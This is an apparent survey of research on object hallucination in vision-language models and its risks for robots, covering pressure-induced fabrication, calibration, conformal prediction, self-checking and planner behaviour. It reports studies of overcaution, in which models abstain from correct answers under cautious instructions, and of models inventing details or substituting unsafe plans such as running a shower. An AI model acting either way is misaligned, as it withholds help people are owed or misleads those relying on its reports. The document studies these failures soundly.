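Earlier tests showed that a question can cause an error by presupposing an object. In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether insistence makes this worse. They generated 600 pictures in which a detail was missing or illegible, such as the name on a badge or the time on a clock, so any specific answer would be invented. They gave three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters five prompts for each picture. The first asked whether the detail was clearly visible. The other four asked for the detail in increasingly insistent ways: a polite request, a plain instruction, a statement that the model was required to answer, and a demand for an immediate answer without refusal.

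Human annotators found many more inventions at the second level of pressure than at the first, but the rate fell for Qwen3-VL at the third level, for Qwen2-VL at the fourth and for MiniCPM-V at the fifth. Hong and colleagues suggest that forceful wording activates the refusals that models learn in safety training. In one of their examples, the fifth prompt led a model to withhold the name on a badge to protect privacy. The test counts this as a success, although the model did not report that the name was illegible. Only MiniCPM-V improved at the most hostile level, so hostility does not reliably trigger refusals even in these three models.

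The design also limits what the results show about tone. The first prompt is a yes-or-no question and the second is a request for a transcription, so the largest increase may come from the change of task. The fifth prompt for clocks is mistakenly worded as a request for a name instead of the time. Most targets are details on objects that are present, so the results apply only indirectly to invented objects.

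Better vision doesn't necessarily protect a model from misleading text. In *DO-Bench*, Wang and colleagues tested two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 with prompts that denied, with growing certainty, that an object was present. The larger model recognised more objects in cropped views (78.3% against 67.9%) but scored lower for staying correct as the prompts became more certain (14.0 out of 100 against 21.8).

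### Cautious instructions that suppress correct answers

A model can also detect something in an image but decline to report it. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked three open models the same questions about the same pictures, with and without an instruction to abstain if the answer was uncertain or not explicitly observable. On POPE, the instruction raised the abstention rate from 0% to 56% for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 6% to 36% for Phi-3-Vision and from 0% to 4% for LLaVA-v1.6.

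Corrupting the picture still changed the score of the first word in these refusals. Gupta and Chakraborty take this as evidence that the models detected the answer but did not give it. The change shows that the picture affected the response, but an unclear picture could also do this by prompting a refusal.

They also intervened directly by computing the average difference between each model's internal signals when it abstained and when it answered, then subtracting that difference during new runs. Phi-3-Vision's correct answers on POPE rose from 55% to 85%, and its wrong answers fell from 9% to 5%, which supports their explanation. Qwen3-VL almost stopped abstaining, but its wrong answers rose from 3% to 33% while its correct answers rose from 41% to 68%. (The published figures add up to slightly more than 100%.) About half of Qwen3-VL's additional answers were wrong, which is no better than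 guessing between yes and no. Either Qwen3-VL was right to abstain on many of these questions, or the intervention made it less able to answer them correctly.

Gupta and Chakraborty attribute the refusals to safety training, but they changed only the instruction and did not compare a model before and after such training. Whatever causes the refusals, an instruction meant to stop a robot from inventing a dishwasher could also stop it from reporting a real glass.

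### Why models miss objects that are present

Some omissions happen because the model gets too little visual detail. Cropped views reduced omissions in *DO-Bench*, but the experiment doesn't show whether they helped by removing clutter or by giving the object more pixels. Cropping does both in models such as LLaVA-1.5, which scale every picture to a fixed size.

None of these experiments varies resolution alone, and none tests transparent objects such as a wine glass. Because glass shows mostly what is behind it, models probably miss a wine glass more often than a mug of the same size. The evidence on occlusion is also thin. Min and colleagues deliberately included small and heavily occluded objects, but their overall scores combine these with easier cases.

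An object's position may matter too. Chen and colleagues found that LLaVA-13B made slightly more errors on objects away from the centre of the picture, and more when all objects of the same kind together covered little of it. An individual object's size made no clear difference, perhaps because the boxes showed the model where to look. These are correlations from one open model. *Dive into the Scene* (2026), a study of decision-making with VLMs, cites Zhu and colleagues (2025), who attribute some such errors to uneven attention, which leads a model to process identical objects differently depending on their position.

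Other omissions happen after the model has detected the object. When a model answered that a person was not holding a spoon, Si and colleagues examined the attention heads that usually locate the object named in a question and found that they had focused on the spoon. They conclude that the model had the right visual features but too little confidence in them, whereas a fabrication comes from high confidence in the wrong features.

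The results of their interventions could also be explained more simply by a shift in a single threshold for answering yes. Increasing attention to the regions that already received the most made the model answer yes more often, and increasing attention to the other regions made it answer no more often. Both effects occurred whether or not the object was present. Lowering a threshold for answering yes reduces omissions but adds fabrications, and visual contrastive decoding, an existing remedy, had this effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B. If a threshold is responsible, adjusting it only trades one error for the other, and a robot would need better visual information, such as a closer view, to reduce both.

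## How well a model's stated confidence matches what it sees

Adjusting a threshold helps a robot only if the model assigns lower confidence to objects it hallucinates than to objects that are present. In that case, the robot can act on high-confidence reports and check the others by looking again or asking someone. Robot builders want a calibrated model, meaning one whose stated confidence matches how often it is right.

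### Stated confidence, token probability and self-consistency

Stated confidence, one of three measures of confidence that researchers use, is a number the model writes in its reply. For example, *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025), a study of such numbers, prompts models for an answer followed by a percentage.

 

Token probability comes from the scores behind the reply. For a question with a fixed set of answers, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, compute it as

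$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the log-probability of the token (a word or fragment of a word) that stands for answer $k$. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "no" 0.2 and other words the rest, its token confidence in "yes" is 0.75. Self-consistency is the share of repeated runs that give the same answer, so 18 matching answers out of 20 would count as 90%.

Measures of a model's confidence can disagree. On multiple-choice questions about pictures, Dang and colleagues found that models often stated high confidence in answers with a low token probability. Token probability also depends on which tokens the software reads. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) notes that capitalised words and words with a leading space have their own tokens, so a program that compares a single "yes" token with a single "no" token may be reading the probabilities of tokens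 the model was not about to write. Self-consistency avoids that problem but needs many runs, and a model that repeats the same mistake every time looks certain.

### Expected calibration error

The usual score for calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_k) - \text{conf}(B_k)\bigr|$$

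Here $|B_k|$ is the number of answers in bin $k$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 95% confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 at 60%, of which 55 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, and each bin holds half of the answers, so the error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10.

A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful. A model that is right 88% of the time and always states 88% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but a robot couldn't use that number to find the wrong 12%. Many papers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

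Calibration also depends on what share of the objects the model is asked about are absent. In the earlier checklist example, the model's "yes" answers were right 82% of the time on a balanced test but 23% of the time on the robot's checklist. A stated confidence of 82% would be calibrated on the test but 59 points too high on the checklist.

### Measurements on object presence

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, measured stated confidence on POPE. They had four open models rate each possible answer and took the highest-rated answer as each model's choice. The last column gives the error after they trained the models to state confidence more accurately.

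| Model | ECE, random | ECE, popular | ECE, adversarial | Adversarial, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The InternVL2 row is the easiest to interpret. Before training, Qwen2-VL rated the correct answer higher only 4% to 11% of the time, far worse than guessing. It may often have given both answers the same rating, in which case its error reflects the evaluation procedure more than its ability to recognize what is in the image.

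InternVL2's accuracy fell from 78% on the random version to 66% on the adversarial one, and its calibration error rose by almost the same amount. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its accuracy and calibration error add up to its average stated confidence, which was about 85% on the random version and 84% on the other two. The sums for the other three models also stay within a point across the versions. Apparently none of the four models lowered its stated confidence when the absent objects became more plausible.

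Zhao and colleagues added noise to the part of each picture that showed the object and trained the models to state less confidence as the noise increased. Adding noise to the whole picture did not help. Because models gave inflated ratings when asked about their own certainty, the researchers worded the question as a judgement of someone else's answer.

Token probability can do better, but its performance varies greatly between models. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) tested how well token probability separated right from wrong answers on POPE.

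| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 88% | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 88% | 0.82 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74% | 0.71 |
| Idefics3-8B | 89% | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88% | 0.54 |

Four of these models are about equally accurate, yet their AUROC ranges from 0.54 to 0.85. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the newest of the six, token probability was nearly useless for flagging wrong answers. But its AUROC is based on only about 43 answers marked wrong, some of which may have been right. Neuhaus and Hein's relabelling implies that about 5% of POPE's labels are wrong, which could account for almost half of the errors of a model with 88% accuracy. Correct answers marked wrong will tend to have high confidence and so lower the AUROC.

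Models do make some mistakes with high confidence. Zhang shows pictures in which three models denied plainly visible objects, or misread other details, with a token probability above 0.99. Blurring the relevant part of the picture hardly changed their output. This suggests that a robot could check an answer with little extra compute by blurring the region, asking again and distrusting the answer if the output hardly changes. On POPE, Qwen3-VL got 10.5% of questions wrong in the fifth where blurring had the least effect, and none wrong in the fifth where it had the most. Combining two versions of the check raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.64, which is still weak. An absent object has no region to blur, so the software blurred the whole picture when it found no region.

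Asking a model to reason first doesn't necessarily make its stated confidence more informative. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains models to rate their confidence in their vision and their reasoning separately. In a manual review of 1,000 answers, visual hallucination was the main cause of high-confidence wrong answers. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of the written reasoning and compared the resulting confidence scores. The visual scores barely changed in 64% to 73% of cases for Qwen3-VL-8B, and in 70% to 79% for the version trained to give separate ratings.

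### Firmer and more detailed inventions under pressure

A model also conveys confidence through its wording. "There may be a candle" and "there are three red candles on the cake" are both fabrications if the cake has none, but a person or a planner is more likely to act on the second. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) graded this difference. It extended the *Tone Matters* experiment to 800 generated pictures and nine open models, and added 200 pictures of scenes that suggest an object but lack it, such as a speaker without a microphone.

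GPT-4o-mini graded each reply from 1 to 5 without seeing the picture. Replies that refused to answer or denied that the object was there got 1, and replies that described only other visible content got 2. Replies with invented content got 3 if they hedged, 4 if they were confident, and 5 if they included several invented details, such as colour and position.

Across five levels of pressure, DeepSeek-VL-7B's average rose from 2.80 at the mildest to 3.33 at the fourth, and Qwen3-VL-8B's rose from 2.01 at the mildest to 2.73 at the fifth. Gemma-4-E4B's average peaked at 1.43 at the third level and returned to 1.00 at the fifth. These averages include replies that invented nothing, so a rise may mean that a model invented things more often, stated them more firmly, or both. Three quarters of the pictures concern unreadable text or clocks, and several models invented almost no objects at any level.

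The study's two measures, a rule-based count and GPT-4o-mini's grades, also conflict. By the rule-based count, at least 14% of InternVL2.5-8B's replies contained inventions at every level. GPT-4o-mini must have graded some of these replies below 3, because otherwise the average grade would have been at least 1.28, and it never exceeded 1.24.

For absent objects, the stronger prompts change the instructions as well as the tone. The fourth tells the model to choose "present" when uncertain, in effect telling it to lower its threshold. Even so, one model stated a confidence of 95 every time while its answer about a microphone went from absent at the first two levels to present at the next two and back to absent at the fifth.

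### Conformal prediction and robots that ask for help

Conformal prediction makes unreliable confidence scores usable by setting the threshold from past results. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robot planning in a system called KnowNo. Their example is a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. KnowNo works as follows:

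1. A language model reads the instruction and a written description of the scene, then proposes four next steps, A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The token probabilities of the five letters serve as confidence scores, $f$.
3. Before deployment, people label the correct option in $N$ sample scenarios. The software computes $\kappa_i = 1 - f(\text{correct option})$ for each, so a high $\kappa$ means the model gave the correct option little confidence.
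4. The user chooses an acceptable failure rate $\epsilon$. The software sorts the $\kappa$ values from low to high and takes the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$ as the cutoff $\hat q$. With 400 scenarios and a failure rate of 15%, that is the 341st.
5. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option with $f \ge 1 - \hat q$. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who chooses an option or stops the robot.

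If $\hat q$ is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.2. If the plastic bowl has a confidence of 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks which one. How low to set $\epsilon$ depends on how much worse a wrong action is than a question.

The method guarantees that

$$P(\text{correct option is kept}) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

provided that the new scenario comes from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios. In that case its $\kappa$ is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking, and the chance that it falls within the first 341 is 341/401, just over 85%. (KnowNo uses a slightly stricter cutoff so that the guarantee holds for a particular calibration set with 99% probability.) Nothing in this argument requires the model's confidence to be accurate. When the researchers substituted GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E,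 planning success stayed at 87%, but the need for help rose from 67% to 86% of cases.

In trials with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo chose correct plans 87% of the time, against a target of 85%. It completed only 76% of the tasks because the guarantee covers the choice of a step and not the grasp that follows. Without help, the robot completed 51%.

KnowNo's main weakness for object hallucination is that it assumes the scene description is correct. If a detector lists a dishwasher that isn't there, the planner may be very confident in a step that uses it, in which case the robot won't ask for help. KnowNo's guaranteed success rate is also an average over all scenarios. If one instruction in ten names an absent object and the robot fails on all of those, it can still succeed in 90% of scenarios and meet its 85% target.

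The guarantee no longer holds when the scene changes. Suppose the robot moves to a dimmer kitchen where the correct option falls below the cutoff in 40% of cases, so the robot keeps it only 60% of the time. The new $\kappa$ values then cluster at the high end of the old ranking. The software can't detect this from its scores because they don't show which option is correct. The robot's actions can also change what it sees next, so KnowNo calibrates multi-step tasks as whole sequences and scores each sequence by its least confident correct step.

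### Later versions for VLMs and VLAs

The later paper *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) calibrates the vision encoder's confidence separately from the planner's, so that uncertainty about what is in view can prompt the robot to look again. A person who hasn't seen the scene can't resolve this uncertainty by choosing from a list of options.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses a VLM to check the predicted outcomes of several possible actions. Its calibration score penalises the VLM for leaving out any suitable option, which encourages the robot to ask about all plausible choices instead of guessing what the user wants. *CPNav* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a VLM's scores for each move as a robot searches for an object. It is meant for unfamiliar buildings, but its guarantee holds only if they are statistically similar to the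 buildings used for calibration.

A VLA does not choose from lettered options, so researchers usually estimate the chance that the whole task will succeed. Zollo and Zemel (2025) made the first study of this kind in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They propose combining confidence across several wordings of an instruction and correcting the scores separately for each component of the motion. *VLAConf* (2026) first scores how well the VLA's internal signals match those from successful demonstrations, then uses recorded successes and failures to turn that score into a probability. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues aim to detect failures on tasks that were not in the detector's training data, early enough for the robot to stop, back up or ask for help.

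None of these estimates measures only whether an object is present. A low chance of success might mean the cup is absent or that it is there but hard to grip.

### Handing the task to a person

Chowdhury and Au (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Failure Detection in Robotic Manipulation*, tested six VLMs on data from real robot movements. They propose having the VLM judge whether it can complete a task and, if not, pause and hand the task to a human operator. They conclude that well-calibrated VLMs can "know exactly when to ask for help".

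A larger test gives less reason for optimism. For *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) collected 2,197 real manipulation attempts from 14 sources and had VLMs judge whether each had succeeded. Mean balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of successes and failures that a model judged correctly, was 0.77, and models trained specifically for this task did worse than general-purpose ones. If a VLM judged both kinds of attempt correctly 77% of the time and one attempt in ten failed, then in 100 attempts it would catch about eight of the ten failures and call a person unnecessarily for about 21 of the 90 successes.

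## Calculations of how a perception error becomes a physical risk

The checker in the last example raised more false alarms than true ones because failed attempts were rare. Reports of rare objects can be mostly false for the same reason, as the earlier checklist of 80 objects showed, so a detector that is safe to act on for common objects can be unsafe for rare ones.

### Common and rare objects

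Imagine a detector that answers yes in 90% of the scenes that contain an object and in 5% of the scenes that don't. (These rates are only an illustration.) If the object is present in a share $\pi$ of scenes, its base rate, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a "yes" is right:

$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.90\,\pi}{0.90\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

| Scenes that contain the object | "Yes" is right | "No" is wrong |
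|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 27% | 0.2% |

If an object appears in 2% of scenes, 20 scenes in 1,000 contain it. The detector finds it in 18 of those and falsely reports it in 49 of the other 980. A robot could reasonably rely on this detector for common objects such as mugs, but nearly three out of four reports of an object this rare, such as a blowtorch, would be false.

The ratio of the two rates, 90% to 5%, is the likelihood ratio. Here it is 18, so a "yes" multiplies the odds that the object is present by 18. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, calculates how high this ratio must be for a "yes" to be right at least half the time. The answer is 99 at a base rate of 1% and 49 at 2%. At 2%, a detector with a 90% hit rate would need a false-yes rate below 1.9%. Car makers face the same problem with collision warnings. *Alarm Effectiveness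 in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* points out that even a sensitive system with few false alarms will mostly warn of collisions that weren't going to happen, and that drivers dislike false warnings.

The table makes omissions look safer than they are. If the rare object is a hazard, such as a hand next to a kettle, only 0.2% of "no" answers are wrong, but the detector still misses one hand in ten.

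The relevant base rate also depends on what prompted the question. People mostly ask for things that are there, and if the mug is present in 95% of such requests, a "yes" is right 99.7% of the time. The false-yes rate also varies with the scene. Hosseini and colleagues' averages for Qwen3.5-9B imply that a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of about 14 when the co-occurring object that most misleads the model is in view, and roughly 300 when it isn't. A "yes" for a dishwasher is therefore weaker evidence in a kitchen than in a bedroom, although kitchens are more likely to have dishwashers.

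### Many steps, and a model that checks itself

Small errors add up over a task. If a robot makes ten independent checks and each has a 2% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

If a robot has a 2% chance of error on each check and the errors are independent, the risk of at least one error over 50 checks is 64%. To keep the risk over ten checks at 1%, the robot would need an error rate of about 0.1% per check.

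Independence between errors is a strong assumption. If the same misleading reflection fools the robot at every step, the chance of at least one error in ten checks is only 2%, but when one check fails, all ten do. This matters most when the robot looks twice to be safe. If its errors were independent, the imaginary detector would give two false answers in 0.25% of the scenes without the object, and at a base rate of 2%, a double "yes" would be right 87% of the time.

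A VLM can't independently check its own description, because it processes the picture with the same encoder and the same expectations from training. Whatever made it mistake a cabinet for a dishwasher can mislead it again. If the description is also in the prompt, it pushes the model towards agreeing with it. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated these influences in six open VLMs that answered questions about medical images. When the models judged their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. Even when a model solved the problem again without seeing its wrong answer, it repeated the same or a compatible error in 79.0% of cases.

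Suppose the imaginary detector repeated its false answers at that rate. Even if the second look confirmed every real object, two "yes" answers about the rare object would be right only 32% of the time, compared with 27% for one. Medical images probably exaggerate the problem, since Jin and colleagues found that false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images. But the errors Augustin and colleagues found came in groups of similar pictures, so a second photograph from almost the same angle may not help much.

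Using a different model as the checker removes some of the correlation. All six models in the medical study accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At these ratios, a model that accepted half of another model's errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own. But VLMs also tend to approve whatever they are asked to check. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha et al., 2025) tested them as judges of software agents and of a robot arm hanging up a tool. Some detected as few as 50% of failures, even when the agent ran on a different model, and the bias made majority voting less effective.

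### How sure a robot should be before it acts

How much these errors matter depends on what the robot does next. Let $p$ be the probability that the object is there, $B$ the benefit of acting if it is, and $H$ the harm of acting if it isn't, both compared with doing nothing. Acting is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

$$pB > (1-p)H \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

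The rule comes from medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits it to Pauker and Kassirer, who used it to decide when to treat a patient with an uncertain diagnosis and no further test available.

Suppose a completed task has a benefit of 1 and an empty grasp, which wastes a few seconds, has a harm of 0.25. The robot should then reach for the object if it is more than 20% sure the object is there. Pouring boiling water where there is no cup can scald someone, so if that harm is set at 99, the robot should pour only if it is more than 99% sure. When the imaginary detector says "yes" to a rare object, the 27% chance that the object is present is enough to justify a grasp. Even for a common object, the chance is only 82%, which is well below the threshold for pouring.

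The result depends on the value chosen for $H$. When the detector reports no hand near the kettle, it is right 99.8% of the time, which clears the 99% threshold. But in 1,000 such scenes, the robot would pour twice with a hand in the way. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to set $H$ higher. If $H$ is 999, the threshold is 99.9% and the robot shouldn't pour. The rule also requires $p$ to be calibrated, and a VLM's stated confidence often isn't.

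A robot can usually ask someone, which changes the threshold. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, assigns a loss of 20 to carrying out an unsafe instruction, 2 to asking about it and 1 to asking about a clear one. If the instruction is either clear, with probability $p$, or unsafe, acting beats asking when

$$20(1-p) < p + 2(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > \tfrac{18}{19} \approx 95\%$$

The threshold falls to two thirds if the alternative is merely that the robot can't do the task, for instance because an object is missing. In tests on household instructions, new robot settings and an outside benchmark, the system carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions. All the tests used written scene descriptions, so they don't show what would happen if a description included a cup that wasn't there.

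High thresholds can also make a robot useless. Derner tried a version that took its confidence only from a vote among ten sampled answers. Such votes are often unanimous, and every unanimous vote for the same answer gets the same confidence. For two of six model configurations, that confidence was below the threshold, and the robot never carried out a clear instruction.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) calculated when a robot should ask a person why it had failed. If a question was penalized as heavily as three retries and a wrong repair as heavily as ten, the robot should ask when its own diagnosis had less than a 59% chance of being right. If a question was penalized as heavily as six retries, the threshold fell to 24%. VLMs don't seem to apply such a rule by themselves. Six open VLMs that were told the penalties asked about equally often when the penalty for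 a question changed fourfold. It therefore seems better to put the threshold in ordinary software and supply it with the model's measured accuracy.

### Invalid actions with perfect perception

Every error discussed so far started with a wrong belief about the scene. Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, remove that cause by assuming that the policy knows the true state of everything relevant to the task. They define an action hallucination as an action that violates physical constraints, such as a path through a solid obstacle. This can happen even when the robot knows exactly where the obstacle is, so it is different from an object hallucination.

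Many VLAs produce a motion by transforming random noise, so the same scene can lead to different valid motions. In Soh and Lim's example, a robot can reach a microwave by passing a kitchen island on the left or the right. Some noise values produce a left-hand path and others a right-hand path. If the noise changes gradually from a "left" value to a "right" value, the path also changes gradually, because the policy is continuous, and somewhere in between it runs into the island. Noise values close to that point also produce collisions, so the robot has a nonzero chance of colliding. Soh and Lim call this the topological barrier. More training data doesn't remove it as long as the policy keeps using both routes.

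They also derive a minimum for the probability $H_\theta$ of an invalid action (unrelated to the harm $H$ above):

$$H_\theta \ge \sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_i) + \frac{W}{L}\right) - p_i\right] - q(R)$$

Here $M$ is the number of separate groups of valid actions, or modes, which lie at least $2W$ apart. The probability of drawing noise that lies within a radius $R$ and leads to mode $i$ is $p_i$, and the probability of drawing noise outside that radius is $q(R)$. $L$ limits how fast the action can change as the noise changes, and this limit has to hold only within the radius. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

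In the proof, two noise values that lead to different modes must be at least $2W/L$ apart, so each mode's noise region has a border of width $W/L$ that leads only to forbidden actions. A standard result about the normal distribution gives the minimum probability that the noise falls in such a border. The borders don't overlap, so their probabilities add up.

In another illustrative case, two modes have a probability of 0.46 each, $W/L = 0.1$, and $R$ is large enough to ignore $q(R)$. $\Phi^{-1}(0.46)$ is about −0.10. Adding 0.1 gives roughly zero, and $\Phi(0)$ is 0.50. Each mode therefore contributes 0.50 − 0.46 = 0.04, so at least 8% of the actions are invalid. With a single noise value, this would correspond to the robot going left when the value is below −0.1, going right when it is above 0.1, and hitting the island when it is in between. That middle range holds 8% of the bell curve.

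If the policy can change twice as steeply, so that $W/L$ is 0.05, the minimum falls to about 4%. At the original steepness, a robot that passes on the left nine times in ten could get down to about 3%. A robot that always passes on the left avoids the barrier but has no alternative when someone blocks that side.

The argument requires noise drawn from a connected set, a policy that varies continuously with that noise, and forbidden actions between the valid ones. Whether the last condition holds depends on how much motion the policy generates at once. A small step towards the island is harmless because the robot can still turn, but a complete path has to pass the island on one side or the other.

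A discrete choice removes the continuity. If a planner first picks "left", the policy only has to produce left-hand paths. *MOSS* (2026) describes a recent method that predicts a mode before generating the motion, while its own method ties parts of the noise to particular behaviours. Soh and Lim note that a discrete choice moves the burden to the planner. If the planner is a VLM that has overlooked a stool on the left, object hallucination is again a source of risk.

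The barrier appears in small simulations. Soh and Lim trained two kinds of generator on two-dimensional actions with forbidden gaps, and invalid actions became more common as they added modes or increased $W/L$. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off in simulated navigation. The learned policy succeeded at least 99% of the time on two tasks where it changed steeply between routes. On two where it changed more gently, it produced many invalid in-between paths and succeeded 47% and 41% of the time. Those two tasks also had 16 possible routes instead of two or four, so steepness may not explain the whole difference.

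It is less clear how often real robots meet the barrier. Datres and colleagues estimated the number of distinct modes per situation in standard robot training sets. In LIBERO, a common simulated benchmark, the estimate was between 1.01 and 1.03, which leaves almost nothing to interpolate between. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) also reports that multiple modes were absent. But on a real task that allowed two ways of grasping tissue, the estimate reached 2.27, and a policy that averaged them never succeeded.

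Soh and Lim describe two further barriers. The first is that contact tasks leave little room for error. In their model of grasping a mug, seven numbers describe the grasp but only two can vary freely, so each halving of the tolerance requires the policy to concentrate its actions 32 times as densely around the valid grasps. The second, the horizon barrier, is that errors accumulate over many steps, as in the example of the ten checks.

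Adding a checker reintroduces the base-rate problem. If 2% of the proposed plans are valid and the checker has the same error rates as the hypothetical detector, the first plan it accepts is valid only 27% of the time. Soh and Lim therefore recommend using the checker's feedback to improve later proposals, rather than using the checker only as a filter.

### How far better perception would help

Better perception would greatly reduce the first of these risks. Cutting the hypothetical detector's false-yes rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise the chance that a "yes" about the rare object is correct from 27% to 79%, which is still too low for the boiling-water example.

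Some causes of failure are also hard to see. Pathak and Krishna simulated a robot arm that dropped objects because its grip was weak, the object was heavy or the surface was slippery. Their best image classifier identified the cause 55% of the time, against about 35% by chance, while a classifier that used force and gripper measurements was right 99% of the time. The gap is partly due to the simulator, which doesn't draw grip force, weight or friction, but a real camera can't capture these directly either.

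Soh and Lim's result therefore shows that, in principle, better perception alone would not make a robot safe if its policy meets their assumptions. The result does not give an accident rate, because it concerns the motions a policy proposes, and other software can reject those motions. For example, a collision check would reject any path through the kitchen island, provided the island is on the robot's map.

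## Tests of robot planners given tasks that do not fit the scene

A planner decides whether the robot should attempt a task when it combines the instruction with the scene. The later collision check doesn't test that decision. If the scene lacks something the task needs, the planner should abstain. Researchers have tested whether planners do so, using written scenes and photographs from robot datasets, and in both cases most planners usually went ahead with the task.

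### Four kinds of mismatch

For *HEAL*, Chakraborty and colleagues took prompts from an existing benchmark that uses two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. They changed either the instruction or the list of objects in the scene, which gave them 2,574 new prompts of four kinds:

- Distractor: GPT-4o added up to three absent and irrelevant objects to the instruction. "Place books on the shelf" gained the sentence "Be sure not to bump into the printer."
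- Removed object: The researchers deleted an object that the task needs from the list.
- Synonym: GPT-4o renamed the listed objects, so that soap became detergent.
- Contradiction: The researchers replaced the whole list with objects from an unrelated scene. A planner told to do the laundry might have only a table, a cupboard and a plate.

Distractors and synonyms leave the task possible, so the original plan is still correct. After a removal or a contradiction, the planner should return no plan.

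Twelve models wrote symbolic goals for these prompts. The main score, a version of CHAIR adapted to plans, is the share of objects named in the goals that are not on the list. The table gives this score for some of the models in VirtualHome.

| Model | Original prompt | Distractor | Removed object | Synonym | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7% | 25.6% | 20.4% | 17.0% | 38.5% |
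| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 22.6% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 0.6% | 22.4% | 5.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 1.3% | 2.1% | 14.4% | 12.7% | 18.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 31.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 6.0% |

Contradictions caused the most hallucination in nearly every model. The highest rate was 57.1%, in a small Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. All of these models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't describe current planners.

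Some of the counted errors are also milder than they look. Claude's worst result came from synonyms, which are naming errors rather than fabrications. In the printer example, the planner set a goal of not touching the printer. That counts as a hallucination, but the robot meets the goal automatically because there is no printer.

The score can also mislead when a planner names few objects. In BEHAVIOR, 73.1% of the objects that Gemma-2-9B named under contradictions were absent, compared with 52.6% in VirtualHome. A second score, adapted from POPE, measures the share of the missing objects that appear in the plans. On that score, Gemma did much better in BEHAVIOR (19.7%) than in VirtualHome (66.8%). Both results are possible if Gemma named few objects of any kind in BEHAVIOR, since an empty plan adds nothing to the first score. Chakraborty and colleagues consider BEHAVIOR easier because its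 instructions are close to the goals themselves, such as placing a modem under a table, whereas VirtualHome may ask the planner to write an email and work out the steps itself. Neither score measures the share of plans with at least one invented object, which would be more useful to a robot builder.

### Unsafe plans without invented objects

A plan can get a perfect score and still be unsafe. The plan to turn on a shower because there was no washing machine contained no hallucinated objects, but a robot that carried it out would run water over anything or anyone in the shower.

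Other plans contained equally odd substitutions. One planner, told to pick up a cat and stroke it, wrote that there was no cat and the goal could not be fulfilled, then set the goal of grabbing some clothes. Another, told to wax the dust off a vehicle, set goals to remove the dust from a bed and a door.

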